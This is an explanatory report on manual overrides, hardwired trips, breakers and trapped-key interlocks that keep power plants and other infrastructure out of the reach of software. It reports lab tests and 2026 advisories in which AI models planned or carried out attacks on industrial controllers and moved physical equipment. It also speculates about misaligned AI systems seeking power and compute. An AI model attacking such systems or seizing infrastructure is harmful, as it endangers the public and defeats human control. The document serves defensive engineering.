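# Manual Overrides and Non-Digital Interlocks: Keeping Physical Infrastructure Out of AI Reach

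## What a human-only control point is and what it protects

A human-only control point is a place where only a person physically present can start, stop or release a piece of equipment, whatever the software does. Examples include the handwheel on a water main, the handle of a simple circuit breaker, and a padlock through an open switch. Most kinds are older than the computers around them, and engineers installed them for ordinary reasons, such as protecting an electrician who is working on a motor.

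Power stations, waterworks, data centres and many weapons now run largely through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its use keeps growing through two common practices: digital retrofits, in which owners replace analog or mechanical controls in existing equipment with programmable ones, and remote operation, in which staff control equipment from another site over a network. Both can save money and improve safety, but they can also remove a human-only control point without anyone deciding to. For example, a new valve may come with a motor and no handwheel, and nobody thinks to order the handwheel separately.

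An AI system that gains access to operational technology (OT) can operate any equipment the OT controls. This is true whether human attackers are using the AI or the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. If the last step requires a person to operate a physical control, network access alone is not enough to complete it.

### From the screen to the breaker

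Suppose an operator in a control room wants to open the circuit breaker that feeds a pump motor. The operator clicks a symbol on a screen. A computer draws the screen from a table of stored values, and the click changes one of them. A server sends the change over the plant network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers. The PLC runs in a loop, usually many times a second. On each pass, it copies the state of its inputs into memory, runs its program and sets its outputs to match the result.

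If the program's conditions for opening the breaker are met, the PLC switches on one output, a terminal carrying perhaps 24 volts. This output is usually too weak to operate a large breaker directly, so it drives a relay, which is an electrically operated switch. The relay's contact closes a stronger circuit through a coil inside the breaker. The coil releases a latch, a spring forces the breaker's contacts apart, and the motor stops.

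The result then travels back to the screen. A small switch on the breaker's mechanism changes position, the PLC reads it, the server updates the table, and the symbol changes colour. The operator sees only the colour change. A motorised valve works similarly, with a motor or compressed air to move it and a position switch on the stem.

Software controls everything from the operator's screen to the PLC's output. A human-only control point belongs after that output, among the wiring and mechanical equipment. For example, if someone opens and padlocks a hand-operated switch in the cable between the breaker and the motor, no command from upstream will turn the motor.

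Other cases are harder to judge by eye. Many panels have a selector marked "local" and "remote". In some, turning it to "local" physically disconnects the wire from the PLC, so that only the push-button beside the breaker can operate the coil. That selector is hardwired, meaning it works through fixed wiring, relays or mechanical parts, with no software in the path. In other panels, which can look identical from the front, the selector is only an input to the PLC, whose program ignores remote commands while the input reads "local". This kind of selector works only while the program remains as its engineers wrote it.

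The same doubt applies to interlocks, which are devices that prevent an action unless a stated physical condition holds. An interlock can be a steel bar that keeps a cabinet door shut while the switch inside is on, or a PLC that keeps a pump from starting while a tank reads empty.

What the equipment does when it loses power also needs checking. Engineers call a design fail-safe if losing power or signal leaves the equipment in its safe state, as when a spring closes a fuel valve once the current stops. Many large breakers aren't fail-safe in this way, because the coil that opens them needs power. If the control battery is dead, they stay closed until someone opens them by hand.

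### AI-enabled attacks in late 2026

By August 2026, attackers were using AI against the computer end of this chain. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 19 August the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens PLCs. Unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts to scout controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet, probably to prepare for later disruption.

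The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC thought none of the weaknesses were new and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The NCSC also published *Cyber chief* in November, with a headline that predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

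On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that "super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI under an executive order. The intrusions the FBI describes range from scouting a network to copying its data, which is well short of operating a circuit breaker.

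*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen ran AI models in an isolated OT lab. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, got from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes, and moved physical equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a test of planning alone by the security company Frenos, which gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and had them make 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. As a security vendor, Frenos has an interest in alarming results, and its test did not include carrying out the plans. But the Booz Allen test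 does show that models can complete every stage of an attack, at least in a lab.

The FBI recommends that organisations revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, because these attacks move much faster than human ones. Isolation here means disconnecting a system from other networks while continuing to operate it, whereas an air gap means the system has no such connection to begin with. A person walking across a plant to a breaker is too slow to stop the attacker from taking over the PLC, but the breaker is useful afterwards. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, describes that stage in Greig's report as "loss of view, loss of control", when commands no longer work and the screen no longer shows what the equipment is doing.

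### Three tests

Whether a control would still be of use at that stage depends on three questions.

1. Can software operate the control?
2. Can software stop a person from operating it?
3. Does the person depend on software for the readings or orders on which they act?

For a fully human-only control, the answer to each question is "no". People usually remember the question about operation, which covers both the remote command path and any automatic function that acts on the equipment without a command.

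The question about obstruction also applies to access to the device. A handle that can't be controlled over a network is of little use behind a locked door if a server can reject the person's badge and there is no mechanical key. Several protections may depend on that same server without anyone having noticed. One fault or attack could then disable several supposedly independent protections at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

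Dependence on readings and orders is the easiest to overlook, because the hardware can work perfectly while the worker acts on false information. Suppose a worker closes a valve by hand because a screen shows a tank overflowing, or because of an order sent in the supervisor's name. If software faked the reading or the order, it has closed the valve through the worker. Simple remedies include a float gauge on the tank or a rule that orders must be given in person.

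All three questions apply to an installation as it is wired and set today. A catalogue page cannot answer them.

### Three breakers that look alike

A circuit breaker is a switch with a latch. The latch holds the contacts together against the pull of a spring, and the breaker trips when something releases the latch. A trip is any protective action that shuts equipment down or disconnects it. For example, three breakers might sit side by side in one switchroom, each a grey box with a black handle.

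In a purely mechanical breaker, a strip of two bonded metals bends as excess current heats it, and an electromagnet responds to a short circuit. Either can release the latch. No signal wire enters the box, so software cannot command the breaker or stop a person from moving its handle. Any overload will still trip the breaker, including one that software caused elsewhere. The handle's position usually shows whether the breaker is open, but contacts occasionally weld shut, which is one reason electricians test for voltage before they touch anything.

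A motor-operated breaker has a motor that moves the mechanism on an electrical command. Software can open or close it, and can close it again moments after a person has opened it. Many models have a manual setting that disconnects the motor, and a place for a padlock. With the setting on manual and the lock in place, software can no longer close the breaker. Some also have an undervoltage release, a coil that must have voltage before the breaker can close. If a PLC controls that voltage, software can keep the breaker open even when someone tries to close it by hand.

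The breaker with a programmable trip unit is the easiest to misjudge. A person opens and closes it by hand, like the mechanical one, but a small processor measures the current, compares it with stored settings and releases the latch when the current exceeds them. Software can therefore open the breaker but not close it. A person can always open it, but cannot keep it closed while the processor keeps tripping it. If someone has raised the settings too far, the breaker may not trip when it should, and the handle will look no different. Staff can change the settings over a network on some models, but only at the front panel on others.

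| Breaker | Can software operate it? | Can software stop a person from operating it? | Does the person depend on software for readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely mechanical | No | No, if the door has a mechanical key | No, with a gauge or tester at hand |
| Motor-operated | Yes, unless set to manual and locked | Sometimes, through an undervoltage release | Only if the operator relies on the remote display |
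| Programmable trip unit | It can open the breaker but not close it | It can stop a person keeping it closed | Yes, for the current and the cause of a trip |

### Stopping, preventing, permitting and running

The trip-unit breaker lets a person reliably turn a motor off, but not reliably keep it on. The term "manual override" doesn't distinguish between these two powers, and there are four in all that need to be separated.

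Stopping means ending something already under way, as a red emergency button does. Preventing a start means keeping idle equipment idle, typically with a padlock. Permitting means that the equipment stays idle until a person acts, as with a key that someone must turn before a weapon can fire. Preventing, by contrast, depends on someone applying the block, and the machine will run if nobody does. A two-person rule makes permission stricter by requiring two authorised people to act together.

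Running is by far the largest of the four. It requires manual operation, which means running a process safely by hand without central computer control. That takes trained people and instruments they can trust, as well as manual controls.

Much of the difference depends on how the switches are wired. If a hand switch is in series with the software's switch, current flows only when both are closed, so either the person or the software can stop the motor. If the hand switch is in parallel, the person can start the motor but cannot stop it while the software's switch is closed. To be able to both start and stop the motor regardless of the software, a person needs something that takes the software's switch out of the circuit, as the hardwired selector does.

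A stop switch gives a veto. Custody is the broader practical ability to decide who may use an asset, including the ability to keep it running and to withhold it. Suppose a hydroelectric station, cut off from the wider grid, supplies 30 megawatts to a data centre and 10 to a town, and its crew wants to deny power to the data centre. If their only hand control is the main stop, the town loses power too. If they can open the data centre's breaker separately, the turbine suddenly loses three quarters of its load and speeds up. Unless something cuts the water flow within seconds, the overspeed protection shuts the station down and the town still loses power. To cut off the data centre and keep supplying the town, the crew must be able to run the plant themselves. They need a way to regulate the water without the compromised software, and they probably have to shed the load in steps.

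Custody could matter a good deal if misaligned AI systems came to need things that people still held. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. Gruetzemacher uses the list to show what people could cut off in an emergency, and recommends that large energy systems keep a physical shutdown for this purpose. People might also use their control of this infrastructure to bargain with AI systems.

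Suppose there were several such systems, with goals that conflicted with one another's and with ours. Each would benefit from having power, computing and perhaps weapons, and from denying them to its rivals. If none could seize these resources through a network, each would have some reason to bargain with the people who held them, or at least to leave those people in place, as long as that was easier than using force, deceiving them or building replacements. This is conjecture, and it requires people to have more than a veto. If they can only shut down a power station, they depend on whichever system runs it, and carrying out their one threat would cut off their own electricity.

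## Choosing which functions to keep out of software's reach

Few modern power stations could be run entirely by hand, though that would give their crews full custody of them. Some protective actions have to happen within a fraction of a second, and the grid now depends on automatic adjustments that no control room could make by telephone. In 2016 Brent Stacey, an associate director of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the US government laboratory behind much of the work in this field, told senators that going back to large-scale manual control was "unfeasible". *Statement of Mr Brent J Stacey* (Stacey, 2016) lists what the country would lose: a wider mix of energy sources, reliable service in rural areas, and the savings from balancing supply against demand. Stacey proposed protecting only the few places where a failure would threaten national security.

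So engineers need a way to find those few places.

### Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering

INL's method is Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), which a team of engineers and security specialists carries out with the owner in four phases. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes that the attacker is already inside, has every password, can reach every control system, understands the equipment and has plenty of money. The team can then assess how much harm an attack could do without asking how likely it is, which owners can rarely answer.

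In phase 1, the team agrees on how much harm is too much. An electricity company might choose any outage on its transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair. The team lists events that would cross that line, discards any that an attacker couldn't cause through computers, and scores the rest. In the INL example, each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria, and the severity score is

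100 × (3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C) / 70

where A is the area affected, D the duration, B the breadth of the attack, I the loss of confidence in the system's integrity, S the danger to people and C the cost. The 70 is the highest total possible.

Freeman and colleagues apply this scoring method to a real accident that involved no attacker. A new plant lost power to its control system, neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million. The event scored 5 for duration but only 1 for area, because the company could supply its customers in other ways. Its total score was 38 out of 70, or 54%.

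With the formula's weights, an event that could kill several people but do no other harm would score only 10 points out of 70, or 14%, well below the ruined turbine. Owners can raise the weight on safety, but several moderate harms can outrank a death in any weighted sum. A sensible team would add a rule that any event that could kill someone goes forward whatever its score.

In phase 2, the team traces everything that the worst events depend on. It starts with the equipment that would have to fail and works backwards through controllers, networks, suppliers, manuals and maintenance staff, looking for things that people trust without checking. The resulting file would help an attacker, so the team has to decide how to protect it before collecting anything. In phase 3, the team takes the attacker's point of view and looks for choke points, places that many routes to the same harm must pass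 through and where one well-placed device can block them all.

Phase 4 covers the choice of remedies. INL calls a remedy a "protection" if it makes the harm impossible to cause through computers, and a "mitigation" if it only helps people detect, contain or recover from an attack. Its example of a protection is a separate float switch on a tank filled by a PLC-controlled pump. The switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. An attacker who controls the PLC can still start the pump and falsify the level on the screen, but can't overfill the tank.

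Nobody operates the float switch, so it isn't a human-only control point. It is better than one for preventing an overflow, because it works when nobody is on site. But it can only stop the pump, so it can't help the owner fill the tank while an attacker controls the PLC.

*Statement of Mr. Zachary D. Tudor* (Tudor, 2017) reports that INL had completed a first pilot with a major US electricity company by October 2017. Peterson (2021), who interviewed Andy Bochman and Sarah Freeman about their book on CCE, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it was "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology". The complaint is partly fair, because two of the four phases study the attacker's route, which matters less than making the harm impossible if a capable attacker will get in whatever the owner does. An owner with little money could reasonably go straight from the phase 1 list to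 asking where a float switch would be enough.

### Cyber-Informed Engineering

Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) is the broader approach, for engineers designing or altering any physical system with digital controls. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) lists twelve principles. Consequence-focused design comes first. Engineers identify the functions a system must deliver and the results it must never produce. As in CCE, they can consider the likelihood of an attack later.

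The principle of engineered controls then asks what could prevent those results or limit the damage. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, borrow a ranking from workplace safety, with the most effective remedy at the top. For the tank, it might look like this:

1. Eliminate the digital function: fill the tank through a hand valve.
2. Substitute something less capable: replace the PLC with a simple timer.
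3. Add an engineered control: fit the float switch.
4. Write a procedure: have a worker check the level every hour.
5. Protect people from the result: build a wall around the tank to hold the spill.

Wright and Sachs give a manual override as an example of an engineered control, and warn that the team must make sure the override doesn't depend on anything digital. They also admit that elimination is rarely possible.

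Another principle is design simplification. Equipment often comes with functions the buyer doesn't need, and it is better to remove them or not buy them than to hide them. Wright and Lampe point out that hiding functions from authorised users doesn't hide them from an attacker who gets in. A breaker without a motor is safer in this respect than one with a motor disabled in software.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has also built a database of engineered controls. In *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation*, Conklin sorts them into six families according to whether they remove a route of attack, reveal an incident, resist its effects, redirect the process, speed up recovery or adapt the system afterwards. Conklin calls them "non-digital methods", but INL's September 2025 report on the database, *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, describes controls that act at "the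 physical and algorithmic levels", and algorithms normally run on computers. Software may therefore be able to operate or obstruct a control in the database, even if the control is good engineering.

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025), a guide that INL published the same month, shows how to make the choice. Its example is a microgrid, a small power network that can separate from the main grid and run alone. Engineers define the microgrid's purpose and functions, write down the data and automatic steps behind each function, ask what would happen if someone manipulated each step, and look for remedies.

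In one of the steps, the computer that manages the battery compares the battery's temperature with a stored limit and disconnects any module that gets too hot. If an attacker raised the limit, the battery could overheat and catch fire. The guide's remedy is a separate thermostat, set 10 degrees above the computer's limit and wired to the switch that disconnects the module. Maintenance staff would check the thermostat's setting every season.

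An attacker could also lower the limit, making the computer disconnect healthy modules just when the site needs backup power. The thermostat can prevent a fire by disconnecting a module, but it can't keep one connected, so the attacker would still control whether the battery runs.

Lampe and colleagues handle the loss of power differently. Their example owner decides that losing the whole microgrid is the worst acceptable outcome, and gives operators a network disconnect they can reach and a procedure for shutting the microgrid off and running on grid power alone, which works as long as grid power is available.

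### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Michael Assante contributed a lot to the idea that some grid equipment should stay beyond the reach of software. He trained in cyberdefence as a naval intelligence officer, became chief security officer of a large US electricity company, and moved to INL in 2005. There he led a $2 million test in which remote signals destroyed a generator. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes the test as the first proof that such signals could wreck an industrial machine. Assante is also the first person named on a patent application for CCE, *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering and Related Systems and Methods* (Assante, 2019).

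In 2015 Assante, Bochman and Tim Roxey, who worked for the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, urged owners to isolate critical equipment from increasingly complex control networks. Two months later, hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine, and crews restored power by operating switches by hand. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch took up the idea of isolating equipment and introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, and again in 2017 and 2019 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*, 2019).

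The bill's sponsors called their approach "retro". Fairley describes several versions of it: strengthening manual backups, keeping some equipment under manual control all the time, and choosing not to install some digital controls. Roxey was developing another, a small box that would sit between the control system and a large pump and block switching commands that could damage the pump. The box had no network connection and nobody could reprogram it, so a person had to go to it to change anything.

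The power industry was divided. In Power Magazine's *UPDATED* (2017), Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos and had worked on the US investigation in Ukraine, supported simpler and analog protections as "one more tool in the toolbox". He warned that they wouldn't stop attackers from using a system's legitimate functions against it, as had happened in Ukraine. Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute doubted that the idea would work at all. He said the grid had become far more complex since the days of analog control, and that inserting analog devices would have unintended consequences. He expected it to compromise newer functions such as integrating renewables.

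They were partly talking about different things. Manning's objection is strong against returning the grid to analog control but much weaker against a device that protects a single pump.

Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as Section 5726 of the annual defence act, a few months after Assante died. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ordered a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. The pilot would evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical systems, such as using "analog and nondigital control systems". A working group would assess the results and write a national engineering strategy. Congress authorised $11.5 million for the work and gave no agency new power to regulate.

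*CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (Department of Energy, 2022) describes the working group's public output, which includes 20 new categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems, a set of model designs for control networks, a searchable table of more than 75 standards, and the national CIE strategy of June 2022. It does not report any trial of analog controls.

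The law also required a final report to Congress within two years of the first spending. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page still listed the final report as coming "soon", and no public copy has been found. An unpublished report may exist, since the law requires the government to withhold information companies shared under the programme. People outside the programme still have no answer to the question that made the bill famous, which is how well "retro" controls work in practice.

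### Does AI make the case stronger?

Steffenson, who manages INL's research on cyber-enabled sabotage, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that owners should keep up their digital defences but move the functions that can't be allowed to fail out of digital reach. He starts from Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. For three decades, he writes, defenders caught up after each advance by attackers, but only because the gap stayed small enough to close. AI now shortens months of skilled work and makes it possible for many more people. He argues that owners who rely on digital defences alone will have to spend more and more to stay as secure as they are now.

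If one failure would destroy a turbine or kill people, a defence that works 99 times in 100 isn't good enough. A float switch works just as well when the attacker's model improves. This reasoning holds even if defenders usually win, and nothing in the disclosure shows that they must lose. They can use the same models, and Anthropic gathered technology and security companies into a coalition, Project Glasswing, so that they could. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

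Steffenson's economic claim is weaker. He says redesign is becoming competitive with endless spending on digital defence, but gives no figures. This is easy to believe for a thermostat or a float switch, but harder for controls that need people. Staffing one post around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once leave and training are included. At an assumed $120,000 per person, that post costs $600,000 a year for as long as the plant runs.

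The need for speed limits which functions can return to manual control more strictly than money does. Freeman and colleagues note that owners automated some processes because people couldn't respond quickly enough to keep them safe and reliable. Returning those processes to manual control would make the plant safer during an attack but more dangerous the rest of the time. Manual operation is also less efficient, since a crew will burn more fuel for the same output and follow changes in demand less closely.

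Given these costs, protection should be automatic and non-digital where danger develops in seconds. Staff are worth paying for where someone has to decide who gets power, or keep equipment running after the computers can no longer be trusted.

### An illustration: a gas-fired plant and a data centre

Suppose a plant has three 50-megawatt gas turbines, two running and one in reserve. It supplies 70 megawatts to a data centre and 10 to a nearby town, and it has no connection to the wider grid. An adversary controls every computer on the site. The scores below are also assumptions for illustration.

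The table uses CCE's scale of 0, 1, 3 and 5 but has fewer criteria than CCE. The safety score is three times the danger to people, plus twice the damage to equipment, plus the outage. The custody score is three times the loss of the crew's ability to keep the plant running, plus three times the loss of their ability to withhold power from one customer. The maximum for each score is 30. Each function is scored as if the other seven still worked.

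| Function | People, equipment, outage | Safety score | Running, withholding | Custody score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting off fuel in an emergency | 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 5, 3 | 24 |
| Stopping a turbine that spins too fast | 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 5, 1 | 18 |
| Connecting a generator in step with the others | 3, 5, 5 | 24 | 5, 1 | 18 |
| Oiling the bearings as a turbine slows down | 1, 5, 5 | 18 | 5, 0 | 15 |
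| Regulating speed and output | 1, 1, 3 | 8 | 5, 5 | 30 |
| Switching each customer's supply separately | 1, 1, 3 | 8 | 3, 5 | 24 |
| Starting a turbine without outside power | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 5, 1 | 18 |
| Tuning for fuel efficiency | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | 3 |

If the aim is safety and the budget covers four non-digital controls, the four highest-scoring functions are the clear choice. Each can ruin a turbine, and an adversary who controls all the computers could ruin all three turbines at once. The owner might fit a hardwired fuel shut-off with a button, a mechanical overspeed trip, a Roxey-style device that blocks badly timed connections, and an oil pump that starts directly from a pressure switch. Only the shut-off button needs a person to operate it. Regulation scores only 8 because, if the software misuses it, the other protections shut the turbines down before anyone gets hurt.

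That shutdown is the problem for custody. Regulation moves to the top, because a crew that can't control the turbines' speed can't keep them running if the software acts to stop them. The crew also can't cut off the data centre without cutting power to the town, as at the hydroelectric station described earlier. Separate switching of the two customers moves up to joint second. Starting without outside power moves from near the bottom to the middle, because a crew that can shut the plant down but not restart it can withhold power only once.

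Only the fuel tuning can safely be left to software alone. The custody list is the safety list plus three more functions. Choosing only the top four from the custody column would be a mistake, because people need the overspeed trip and the oil pump even more when they run turbines by hand.

The three extra functions are also the expensive ones. They might need someone at the turbines, someone at the switchgear and a supervisor. At five people per post, that means 15 trained staff and $1.8 million a year on the wages assumed above, though those people could do other work on normal days. A worse problem is that many modern gas turbines rely on a digital controller to keep the flame stable as the load changes, and no operator can take its place.

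The owner could settle for less and install a few small gas engines with mechanical governors, enough to supply the town's 10 megawatts. The crew could then carry out a threat to cut off the data centre, because the town would still have power when the big turbines tripped. They still couldn't promise the data centre its 70 megawatts, because that supply would depend on the turbines' software.

Either way, the crew controls only what is inside the plant's fence. Freeman and colleagues use the gas pipeline as their example of a choke point outside a power company's control. Unless the plant stores its own fuel, whoever controls the pipeline can stop both the turbines and the engines.

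## Hardwired trips, breakers and mechanical limits in power plants

Most of the protections suggested for that gas plant are devices that power stations have used for decades. They are best documented publicly at US nuclear plants, because the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes manuals on how the equipment works and reports on how it has failed. The equipment has usually worked, but at Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, non-digital parts stuck twice when the plant needed them.

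### How a reactor trips

A relay's coil holds a contact closed while current flows, and a spring opens the contact when the current stops. Nuclear engineers use relays to build de-energise-to-trip circuits, in which current flows all the time and its loss causes the trip. These circuits are fail-safe because a cut wire or a blown fuse shuts the reactor down. A coil that needs current to cause the trip can fail without anyone noticing. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-62* describes an example at the Peach Bottom plant in 1986, where a break in such a coil's circuit could have kept a breaker closed when the voltage became abnormal.

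NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on reactors built by Westinghouse, traces a trip through the older, relay-based design. Four instruments measure the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Each controls an electronic switch that keeps current flowing to relays in two independent sets of logic, called trains. If the pressure climbs too high, this happens:

1. One instrument reads more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, and its switch turns off.
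2. Its relays open their contacts in both trains. The reactor keeps running, because the logic requires two instruments to agree.
3. Another instrument passes the limit and its relays open too. Current can no longer reach the undervoltage coils in the two trip breakers.
4. Without current, each coil releases a latch and a spring opens the breaker.
5. The mechanisms that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

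The reactor trip breakers are in series, so either one can cut power to every control rod. One broken instrument can neither trip the reactor nor prevent a trip. The plant's ordinary control system gets copies of some readings through one-way amplifiers, which let no signal back into the protection circuits. According to *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the relay version of the protection logic for a large reactor has about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts. *Westinghouse RPS System Description* reports that about 70% of these protection systems use solid-state electronics for the logic instead.

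A person can bypass nearly all of this. The control room has two trip switches, and either one can trigger a trip. Rosa, who headed the NRC's instrumentation and control branch, described the wiring in a letter to Westinghouse. The switch directly cuts power to the undervoltage coils and sends power to a shunt coil, a separate part in each breaker that opens the breaker when current flows through the coil.

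Rosa was writing because Westinghouse didn't want to test the shunt coils separately. The company had told the NRC in April 1982 that the coil was simply a standard part of the commercial breaker. Its safety analyses didn't rely on the coil, because it needed power to work and so wasn't fail-safe. Westinghouse said testing it would bring "no safety benefit". Rosa replied that two different ways of opening a breaker made a trip more reliable, and that a plant shouldn't run for 40 years without anyone confirming that both worked.

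NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) describes a failure at Salem's Unit 1 on 25 February 1983, ten months after Westinghouse's letter. The water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed because their undervoltage mechanisms had stuck. About 30 seconds later an operator tripped the reactor from the control room, and the shunt coils opened the breakers. NRC's *Issue 75* adds that both breakers had also failed three days earlier, and attributes the failures to wear from poor maintenance.

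The operator succeeded because the hand switch was connected to a different coil. If it had only cut power to the undervoltage coils, as the automatic system did, it would have failed too. A human-only control can fail together with the automatic one if both depend on the same part.

The NRC then ordered owners of Westinghouse reactors to connect the automatic trip to the shunt coils as well, and to test the two coils independently. NRC staff also wanted a separate test of the hand switch's contacts at every refuelling. The NRC reported a problem outside Salem too, at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, where two of one unit's eight trip breakers took about six seconds to open.

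Having two breakers helped with later faults. NRC recorded that at Sequoyah in Tennessee in January 1985, one breaker failed to open with the reactor at 96% power, but the other dropped the rods. NRC's *IN 85-18, Supplement 1* (1991) reports a similar case in which a failed circuit card held one breaker closed. The rods were already in when operators noticed the closed breaker after about 22 seconds and opened it with the hand switch.

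### Overspeed trips and relief valves

A generator connected to a large grid turns at almost constant speed. If it is suddenly disconnected, steam keeps driving the turbine against almost no resistance, and within seconds the turbine can spin fast enough to break apart.

The traditional protection is a weighted bolt in the turbine shaft, which a spring holds in. The force needed to keep the bolt in place is

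F = mrω²

where m is its mass, r its distance from the centre of the shaft and ω the speed of rotation. At 10% above normal speed, a typical trip setting, the force is 21% higher. The spring can no longer hold the bolt, which moves outward and strikes a lever. The lever opens a valve and drains the oil whose pressure keeps the steam valves open. Springs or hydraulic pressure then shut off the steam.

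Taylor and Smith (2009), in *Turbine Overspeed Systems and Required Response Times*, warn that mechanical overspeed trips tend to stick. They say most users will have heard "let's wait for a little bit" during tests, but a real overspeed leaves no time to wait. In one case, an incorrectly assembled mechanism had appeared to work for years even though its bolt was striking the wrong part of the lever.

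They consider electronic trips better overall. These usually have three probes that count the teeth on a wheel, and they trip the turbine when two of the three detect that the turbine is spinning too fast. One industry standard allows 40 milliseconds for this. Staff can test each circuit without speeding up the turbine. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, also concluded that replacing the mechanical trip could reduce the risk of damage.

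Taylor works for Woodward, which makes turbine controls, but the argument is convincing for ordinary faults. It doesn't cover attackers. An attacker who can change an electronic trip's settings can disable it, but can't change the bolt's spring over a network. Owners who can afford both should keep the bolt as a backup.

Either kind of trip still depends on the parts after it. In one of Taylor and Smith's tests, a small diode added to suppress electrical noise slowed a solenoid valve (a valve moved by an electromagnet) from about 140 milliseconds to 220. Whoever fits such a diode may not know that it affects the turbine's protection.

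NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes both powered and purely mechanical pressure relief on the same reactor. Compressed air opens the relief valves when instruments signal high pressure, and operators can isolate a leaking one with a remotely controlled block valve. The safety valves need no signal because a spring holds each one shut until the pressure pushes it open. Together, the safety valves keep the pressure below 2,750 pounds per square inch.

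Software that controls the relief valves could let coolant out or keep it in. It couldn't change the springs in the safety valves, although it could make those valves open by raising the pressure.

The strength of the equipment can also be a limit. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, advise engineers to compare how far an actuator can push a process with how much the pipes and tanks can withstand. If a pump can't produce enough pressure to burst a pipe, even with the pump's outlet closed, no command to the pump will burst the pipe. This may be the cheapest protection to include when designing a plant, but it is rarely practical to add later.

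### Trapped keys and lockable disconnects

The devices above act when a measurement passes a limit. Trapped-key interlocks and lockable disconnect switches are closer to the human-only control points described at the start, because a person has to operate them at the equipment.

A trapped-key interlock makes people carry out steps in a safe order. Suppose a high-voltage cabinet has a breaker outside and a locked door:

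1. While the breaker is closed, its lock holds the only key.
2. A worker opens the breaker and turns the key. This pushes a steel bolt into the mechanism, so the breaker can't close, and frees the key.
3. The worker uses the key to unlock the cabinet door. The door's lock holds the key while the door is open.
4. To restore power, the worker must shut and lock the door, take the key back and turn it in the breaker.

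If two breakers feed the same cabinet, the worker may need the keys from both to release the door key. The system fails if someone keeps a spare key. Some versions also have an electromagnet that frees the key only when it receives a signal, such as one indicating that a motor has stopped. If a PLC sends that signal, software can keep the key trapped or release it too early.

A lockable disconnect is a simpler, hand-operated switch with a handle that can be padlocked. It often has blades that leave a visible gap in the circuit when open. Workers normally open the breaker first, because many disconnects can't safely interrupt a heavy current. When several people are working on the same equipment, each adds a padlock and removes it only when finished, so the switch stays open until everyone is done.

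The three tests give these results for typical installations. A person still has to check the wiring on site.

| Device | Can software operate it? | Can software prevent it from working? | Does it depend on software for readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip circuit | Not directly, if no computer output enters it | No, if all bypasses are manual | No |
| Manual reactor trip switch | No, though software may have other ways to trip the reactor | No, if it is wired straight to the breakers | Often, because operators decide from displays |
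| Mechanical overspeed trip | Only by speeding up the turbine | No, if only people can disable it for tests | No |
| Electronic overspeed trip | Yes | Yes, through its settings or program | Yes |
| Powered relief valve | Yes | Yes, by holding it shut or closing the block valve | Usually |
| Spring safety valve | Only by raising the pressure | No | No |
| Trapped-key interlock | No, unless a signal releases the key | Sometimes, if the key needs a signal | No, if the worker tests for voltage |
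| Lockable disconnect | No, if it has no motor | No, if the worker can reach it | No, with a visible gap and a tester |

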